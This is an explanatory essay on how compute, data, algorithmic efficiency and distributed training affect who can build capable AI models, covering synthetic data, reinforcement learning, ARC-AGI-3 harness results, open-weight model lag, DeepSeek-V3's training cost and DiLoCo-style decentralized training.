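| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

Training on the same text four times is therefore almost as good as training on four times as much new text, but passes beyond the 40th add almost nothing. The 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so it can't be multiplied again to account for repeated passes.

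Later work shows that part of this limit came from the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues (2025) kept the dataset at 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute. With the usual settings, larger models and more passes over the data eventually made the results worse, because the models began to memorise their training text. One remedy was stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation. It worked best at about 30 times the usual value.

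They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. They estimate that with unlimited compute, the full recipe would need about a fifth as much data to match the standard one. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they could train a single model an eighth of its size to imitate it and keep 83% of the benefit from ensembling.

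Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, went further by working out how settings such as weight decay should change as models grow. Training on 100 million tokens, they cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 14% compared with earlier recipes. With ensembling, their results kept improving as they added compute.

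Compute can therefore make up for some missing data. It isn't yet clear how much it can make up for in a leading model, because training Llama 3.1 405B took about 156,000 times as much text as Baron and colleagues used. Kim and colleagues predict that their gains will continue with larger datasets, but only a much bigger experiment could confirm this.

### Writing new text

A developer can also use one model to write training data for another. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model with 10¹¹ active parameters writes a trillion tokens, on H100s that achieve 10% of their peak and rent for $2.35 an hour:

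2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP

2 × 10²³ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 560,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.3 million

A start-up could afford a trillion tokens of synthetic text, more than three times the amount of text OpenAI used to train GPT-3, but the text may not be worth training on. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* points out that synthetic text is less varied than human writing and that there is no reliable way to check its quality on most subjects.

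Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a new model on its output, and repeated this for several generations. Errors built up until the models produced repetitive nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the collapse didn't happen if each generation's output was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so total collapse seems unlikely in practice.

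Training a model on rewritten versions of a text has produced better results than repeating the original. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared the two in its report *Kimi K2* (2025). A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9%. Rewriting seems to help a model learn facts it would otherwise miss, but it can't add facts nobody has written down.

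### Learning from checked answers

In some fields, a program can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning can then use the program's scores, so the developer needs problems and a way to check answers, but no human-written solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave the clearest public demonstration. The Chinese developer started with a pre-trained model and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and programming. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this stage, including the further work that produced the finished model, R1, cost $294,000 in compute. The final pre-training run had cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. Neither figure includes experiments, but DeepSeek published its method and the pre-trained model, so an outsider could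 start from those.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, questioned whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when each had one attempt per problem, but the originals solved more when each had hundreds. This suggests that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

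That conclusion is hard to extend to the models of 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that mathematicians had worked on for decades. No earlier model could have memorised that solution. But OpenAI hasn't shown how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning, and mathematics is one of the fields where LeCun expects LLMs to do well. Whether compute can produce the same progress in fields such as management or medicine depends on finding good ways to check answers, which is hard when a hospital may wait years to learn whether a treatment decision was right.

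### Trading researchers for compute

Compute can also make up for a shortage of know-how if a company with few good researchers can get the same results by running many more experiments, but not if every experiment needs a researcher with a good idea.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher. A high value means that substitution is easy, while a value near zero means that the company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions.

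A standard formula shows how much depends on σ. If compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1, then:

Research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table below uses this formula to illustrate what happens when a company multiplies its compute by 100 and keeps the same researchers.

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | No increase |
| 0.5 | About 2 times |
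| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.6 | About 35 times |

The results are the same for a company that multiplies its researchers by 100 and keeps the same compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per researcher, so their baseline model gives a high σ of about 2.6.

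Their alternative model assumes that experiments must grow along with leading models to stay useful. A researcher in 2024 had much more compute than one in 2014, but each large experiment also needed much more. The number of these experiments a company could run per researcher therefore grew far less than compute per researcher did, and the model's estimate of σ is close to zero.

The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions from the same history. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on wages and research compute are limited, and four companies over a decade is a small sample. Both models are probably too simple, since researchers can test some ideas on small AI models but can judge others only at full scale. The proportion of each kind matters a great deal for outsiders. A talented team that rents 100 GPUs can compete on ideas that work at small scale, but it has little chance if progress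 depends on experiments that need 10,000.

AI systems that do research could change this, because companies could then use chips to supply labour too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this could speed up progress. It allows for duplicated effort, so doubling the research input less than doubles the rate of progress. However, it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments stops the process. Whitfill and Wu's estimates disagree on whether that would happen. Although this is unsettled, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, though much of that compute will serve customers.

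### A missing ability that arrived in six months

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of Chollet's tests, somewhat challenges the claim about a missing method. It consists of simple video games without instructions, so players have to explore to work out the goal and how each game behaves. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the best AI score was 0.5%. Chollet told Fast Company that models did poorly because they relied on memory and had never seen these games.

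In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. The score was 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

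| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score and approximate cost | Provider Adapter: score and approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |

At maximum effort, switching Astra's software from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised its score by 36 percentage points and cut the cost by a third. Astra even scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. These results support the view that algorithms matter more than hardware, at least for running a model. OpenAI had also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July by changing two similar settings.

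The 99.9% figure overstates progress between models, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The proper comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement within six months of a launch at which the best model could do almost nothing.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in advance that rapid improvement would be real progress. He also told Fast Company Middle East that even a near-perfect score wouldn't show human-level intelligence, since the games take minutes to learn and people keep learning for decades. His broader claim that the whole approach was to blame for the failure looks weaker now. But he made an exception for a model trained on millions of similar games,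 and OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to rule out that it was trained this way.

ARC Prize was also surprised, because before the launch its researchers expected AI systems to need more moves than people even after learning to win. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

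ARC Prize found that Astra described each game in a compact notation of its own, recording objects, rules and planned moves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that LLMs need explicit symbols and rules, calls this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is or much about how the system works. If OpenAI got this ability from a new method, the sceptics were right that something was missing but wrong about how hard it would be to find. If it came from more compute, they were wrong about what was missing.

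The better harness helps some outsiders more than others. It relies on hidden reasoning that only OpenAI can store and pass back to the model. A customer who pays to use Astra can benefit from it, but someone running an open-weight model on rented GPUs would have to build a comparable system, though they could see all of their model's reasoning.

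## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Estimates of how fast the compute needed falls range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run that only the richest companies can afford now would come within a small company's budget in about six years at the low rate, or in less than two at the high rate.

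### Measuring the fall

Researchers fix a level of performance and track the least training compute that any model has needed to reach it. If that minimum falls from 10²⁴ FLOP one year to 2.5 × 10²³ the next, algorithmic efficiency has improved fourfold. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because better training data also counts towards the improvement.

An early measurement used AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 developers could match its performance with 44 times less compute. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year.

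Hernandez and Brown's result depends heavily on the performance level they chose, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. Early models can reach an easy level with a bit more compute, so better methods seem to add little. Early models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard level, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. If an old method could not reach the level with any amount of compute, the measured improvement is infinite and therefore meaningless. Hernandez and Brown thought their figure of 44 might be a serious underestimate because it leaves out the abilities that image models gained for the first time.

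### From 3-fold to 60-fold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known figure for language models. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall per year, usually rounded to three. Growth in compute still contributed more to overall progress than better methods did.

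This estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It assumes all developers in a given year are equally skilled, which they aren't. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower because of this, or substantially higher. With updated data, the central estimate stayed at threefold, but the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

Predicting text is also not quite what users care about. Tests of more useful skills exist, but models reach top marks on most of them within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. They estimated the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model, which lets them compare two models that never took the same test.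 They then related capability to compute:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because a developer usually trains these with one recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so:

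Yearly fall in compute = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The estimate is 5-fold when based only on the first Llama models, 4-fold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1-fold, meaning no improvement, to 50-fold. Compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, which raises the formula's estimate of how much progress came from better methods. The researchers don't know why that family differs. Other ways of analysing the same data gave central estimates between 2.7-fold and 20-fold.

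The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each score on a combined index of tests, the paper draws a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the lines the author trusted most showed a fall of about 60-fold a year. MIRI forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

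Lines like these often pass through very few models, so one bad starting point can produce a silly answer. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240-million-fold, over a year. One of MIRI's own lines falls 30,000-fold a year.

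The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can use less compute to repeat what others have already done. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress among the leaders because followers can take shortcuts such as distillation. The 2024 study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason. Reasoning models need less training compute for the same score but use more compute for each answer, so part of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to inference. Developers may also have tuned later models more closely to the tests.

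Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter by one of the 2024 study's authors, reviews these estimates and settles on about 10-fold a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The author calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess could change from one day to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two lower figures. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold a year in 2025, and a study of falling prices for open models estimated about 3-fold. The rate therefore seems likely to be several-fold a year, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it is 3-fold or 20-fold.

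### Better data and larger scale

A rate of 10-fold a year is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, but they were released almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

Better data probably explains much of the difference. Developers now filter their training text carefully and use a lot of synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train.

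That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. Counting only a distilled model's final training run overstates the saving, because it omits the compute used to train the teacher model. Ho and colleagues' main estimate excludes models they knew were distilled, but developers don't always say how they trained a model. Distillation saves compute for followers as long as others keep training larger models to learn from. It wouldn't help a small cluster reach a level of ability that no model has reached before.

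Scale may explain much of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods and compared them. The biggest change was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³.

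By one estimate, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gained at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Much of the progress in methods may therefore come from two old ideas that became more useful as training runs grew. At a scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have improved efficiency only 20-fold in total, less than better hardware did.

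This pattern would favour the owners of large clusters, who get the most from each new method. But 10¹⁶ FLOP doesn't require a cluster, since one H100 can perform that many useful FLOP in 25 seconds. Under the rental example's assumptions, $1 million buys about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than the largest scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results. Their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the 20,000-fold figure assumes that a trend continues across at least five more orders of magnitude. They also didn't measure gains from post-training.

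Suppose, as an illustration, that a future method followed the same pattern, in which the advantage grew about fourfold when compute grew 30-fold. A developer with $820 million could buy 820 times as much compute as one with $1 million, and would get an efficiency gain about 16 times as large. Catching up would also slow over time, because each saving makes the required run smaller, and smaller runs benefit less from the next method.

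*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of this idea, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

If A rises from 10 to 100, a developer with 100 units of compute becomes ten times as capable, while a developer with 10 units gains nothing. The paper acknowledges that past progress favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because companies were expanding their clusters and looked for methods that suited larger ones. If so, researchers limited to fixed hardware might find more methods that work on it.

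### From $820 million to $1 million

The largest run in the rental example would cost $820 million. If rental prices stay the same and a developer can use the best methods available, the time until the same result costs $1 million is:

Years = ln(820) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute)

| Yearly fall in compute | Estimate it comes from | Years until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ FLOP | 8.4 |
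| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.9 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.6 |

By then the run would need about 200 H100s for 90 days instead of 160,000. Many organisations already own that number, so they could do the run on the H100s they have now.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the wait at the threefold rate would shrink from 6.1 years to 4.9. If instead H100 rents rose by another 38%, as they did between October 2025 and March 2026, the wait would grow by about three and a half months. The $1 million excludes the cost of experiments, and the leading companies don't publish all their methods, so an outsider might have to wait longer or pay to rediscover them.

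### Access and performance

Greater efficiency also helps leading AI developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where everyone can get better performance from the same budget.

The paper describes three hypothetical developers, with large, medium and small budgets, that all want to build a system with some new ability. As methods improve, the large developer builds it first and the medium one follows. By the time the small developer can afford it, the other two have much better systems. The large developer is therefore likely to discover a dangerous ability first, and has limited time to prepare before others can reproduce it.

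If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then in 3.7 years $1 million would buy the ability that costs $820 million today, and $820 million would buy what would cost $670 billion today. A developer spending $820 million would still have 820 times the compute of one spending $1 million. If the larger developer's spending also grew 2.4-fold a year, as spending on the largest models has, the gap would widen to about 22,000-fold.

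On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, better methods alone would improve the models of somebody who never buys another chip by roughly 0.3 units a year, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, so an equivalent gain on fixed hardware would take a little under two years. The best models have improved by 0.55 units a year, because their developers had more compute as well as better methods, so models on fixed hardware would fall further behind even as they improved.

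How much it matters to lag behind the leading models depends on the use. A hospital doesn't need a leading model to summarise patient notes once a cheap one does the job well, but a company defending its network from attackers who use the latest model still has to keep up.

### Four months behind, or seven

Open-weight models offer a test of the access effect because many of their developers have far less compute than the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

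Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones from January to May 2026. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's top open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

Their test is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

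Even seven months may be too short an estimate of the gap. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could be because some of the outside companies that ran the open models served degraded versions.

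In later results, the lag for particular skills is mostly around half a year. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs in September 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released a model in July that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on key tests. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Both claims could be true, since a model can match the leaders on general tests and still trail them in hacking.

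A half-year lag is already short enough to matter for security. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Some of these models took surprisingly little compute to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $9.5 million in the rental example. It scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which had used 86 times as much compute six months earlier. On its own, this comparison would suggest that the compute needed for a given ability falls even faster than 60-fold a year.

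But Grok 4 is a poor starting point, because GPT-5 had already scored higher with about an eighth of its compute, by Epoch AI's more recent estimate. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and scored nearly 2 points lower, a difference well within the margin of error. That is still a large reduction in under six months, although the compute figures for both closed models are speculative, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had the advantage of working on a problem others had already solved.

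### A year behind on a gaming PC

The lag is a little longer for people who want to run a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on a combined index of tests in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, among the leading models the previous December, had scored 52. At four bits per parameter, the Qwen model needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, less than half of what the card has.

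Small models can look better on tests than they do in use. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33% on a set of difficult science questions in April 2024, slightly better than the 31% GPT-4 had scored the previous June. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many. But when people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they clearly preferred GPT-4's. The first small model in Epoch AI's data to overtake GPT-4 in these comparisons was Google's Gemma 2 27B, two months after Phi-3. Measured by the test, small models lagged GPT-4 by ten months instead of twelve, which isn't a big difference.

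### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is the most famous example of cheap training. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the full training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure is plausible, because Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $5.4 million in the rental example.

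DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million figure covered only the official training run, but many people took it as the cost of building a leading AI model. The figure excludes salaries, earlier research, and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes the cost of an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model that supplied some of the post-training data. It is based on an assumed rental price for the 2,048 GPUs, not on what DeepSeek paid for them. If the final run made up the same share of research and development compute as at OpenAI or MiniMax, the total compute would have cost between $25 million and $56 million, before salaries.

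For measuring efficiency, however, the final training run is the right comparison. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and used less than a sixth of the compute, yet scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-4's 126. That is a fall in compute of about 2.8-fold a year, almost exactly the 2024 estimate. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen faster than that, because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model.

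### Running a copy and training a model

When DeepSeek released its model's parameters, anyone could download them and have the model's abilities that day. Falling training costs alone would not have given outsiders those abilities for some time. At one byte per parameter, the model's 671 billion parameters fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which cost about $27,000 a month to rent at $2.35 per GPU-hour. Training the model had taken 2,048 GPUs for nearly two months and a team with the expertise to use them.

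The short lags above therefore apply mostly to running models. A company can use an open-weight model a few months behind the best, and adapt it fairly cheaply, because another company spent millions of dollars training it and then gave it away. But the download doesn't include the training data or the experience of the people who built the model, so a company that uses it is not much closer to training the next one.

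It also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. Meta released the Llama models openly but withheld the parameters of Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. Alibaba also withheld the parameters of Qwen3-Max, one of the largest models in a mostly open family. If the other developers stopped publishing too, a group with 16 rented GPUs could keep using the models it had already downloaded. To train a better one, it would have to wait for training costs to fall and then find a few hundred GPUs that could work together.

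## Whether rented or scattered chips can replace one large cluster

One GPU running for 114 years supplies a million GPU-hours, as do a million GPUs in separate homes running for one hour. Neither is much use for training a large model. The single GPU would take too long, and the million home GPUs would spend nearly the whole hour waiting for data from one another.

Training is hard to divide because each step starts from the result of the one before. Each step uses one batch of text to calculate the gradient, which determines how to change each parameter. Extra chips can make a step faster, but the steps still have to run in order.

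A large model also doesn't fit on one chip. With common settings, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s, not counting the memory used to process the text.

### Three ways to divide the work

Developers combine several methods of spreading a model over many chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, a report from the start-up Pluralis Research, describe the main ones:

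| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, and part of each batch | The gradient, which has one number per parameter | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Results for the next layers, and gradients on the way back | For every small piece of a batch |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results of the layer's multiplications | Several times in each layer |

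Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so developers usually keep it within one server, where GPUs can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Links between servers in the same cluster carry tens of gigabytes per second, which is enough for pipeline and data parallelism. Meta used all three methods to train Llama 3.1 405B, plus a fourth that divides long texts. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism because its H800 GPUs had slower links within each server than Meta's H100s.

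A good home connection carries a few hundred megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the speed between servers.

### Nineteen minutes or three seconds

The following illustration uses data parallelism to train a 70-billion-parameter model, with each number in the gradient stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

Gradient: 70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes = 1,120 gigabits

At 1 gigabit per second: 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

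At 400 gigabits per second: 1,120 ÷ 400 = 2.8 seconds

At 1 gigabit per second, once every 500 steps: 1,120 ÷ 500 ≈ 2.2 seconds per step

Suppose the calculation in each step takes 4 seconds, about what a thousand H100s would need for a batch of 4 million tokens. If the chips synchronised over the slow link after every step, they would spend only 0.4% of the time calculating. Synchronising every 500 steps would raise that share to 64%, slightly higher than if they synchronised over the fast link after every step.

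This comparison makes the slow link look better than it is. A real cluster has many fast links in parallel and sends much of the data during the calculation, so it loses far less than 2.8 seconds. The example also sends the gradient only once, while the usual method of averaging gradients moves about twice as much data over each connection. It leaves out delays and dropped connections. Most importantly, it assumes that the model learns equally well when its copies train separately for 500 steps.

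Many home connections are also much slower than 1 gigabit per second, especially for uploads. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses 60 megabits per second as a typical speed. At that speed, training DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years.

### Waiting for the slowest machine

In ordinary training, a step can't finish until every chip has done its part, so one slow machine holds up all the others. A broken one can stop the run until the developer restarts training from the last saved copy of the model. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours.

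Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows:

Time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

Meta's record works out at roughly one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. A run on a million equally reliable GPUs would be interrupted about every three minutes. Scattered machines are interrupted more often, because their owners can also switch them off without warning.

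### DiLoCo and its successors

A method from Google DeepMind made the 500-step idea practical. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided the work between sites that each hold a full copy of the model:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site calculates the difference between its old and new parameters.
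4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model, and every site continues from there.

For M sites, the last two steps are:

Average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over sites of (starting parameters − site's new parameters)

New shared parameters = outer update (starting parameters, average change)

The outer update has momentum, so it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds. This works much better than simply averaging the copies. A site can be a whole cluster that uses the ordinary methods internally, in which case only the links between sites can be slow.

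Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training using eight sites while communicating 500 times less. Later experiments by Charles and colleagues (2025), reported in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, did find a loss in performance. Epoch AI calculates from their results that going from one site to eight hurts performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, training on 10,000 sites would take six times as much compute as training in one cluster, though that is a long extrapolation.

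DiLoCo sends less data in total but still sends it all at once, so the sites in the example would stop for 19 minutes after every 500 steps. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times while training continues. Combining this with 4-bit numbers reduces the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI.

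Sites can also send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, which takes blocks of 4,096 changes and sends the 64 largest from each. Every value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits, or about 146 times less

Each site keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send.

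All these versions can still get stuck waiting for a slow site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets every site keep training while a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready. The paper simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, about six times the rate in Meta's run. Ordinary training used 27% of the available chip time productively, or 58% if it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised the productive share to 88%.

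These simulated failures barely reduced the quality of the models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained through them averaged 69.8% on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1% for training without failures. But it was important to wait briefly for slower sites. When the researchers mixed two generations of Google's chips and didn't wait, the average on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. A short grace period brought it back to 37.0% without leaving chips idle. Google DeepMind (2026) presents this as a way to keep older chips useful, which would help anyone renting whatever hardware is available.

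But Google ran these tests on its own network, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies linking their own data centres and communities training models over the internet. Both can use the same methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Such a run would get around the limits on electricity at any one site, so these methods could widen the largest companies' lead.

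### Models too large for a home computer

DiLoCo doesn't help someone whose gaming PC can't hold a full copy of the model. Pluralis instead uses pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only a few layers. In its 8-billion-parameter design, the results passed from one group of layers to the next would normally be 671 megabits for a 4,096-token piece of text, and would take over three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis built the model so that these results could be represented with about a hundredth as much data.

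Several machines hold the same layers and have to keep their copies similar, so they average a small random share of the parameters at a time, for example 5%, in the background.

Larger models make the pipeline easier to run over slow links. When a layer becomes twice as wide, the data it sends on doubles but the computation inside it quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. But larger models also need either more memory per machine or a longer pipeline with more transfers.

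### The largest scattered runs

These methods have produced several working models. In the table, the totals for Consilience and Covenant come from the formula in the first section.

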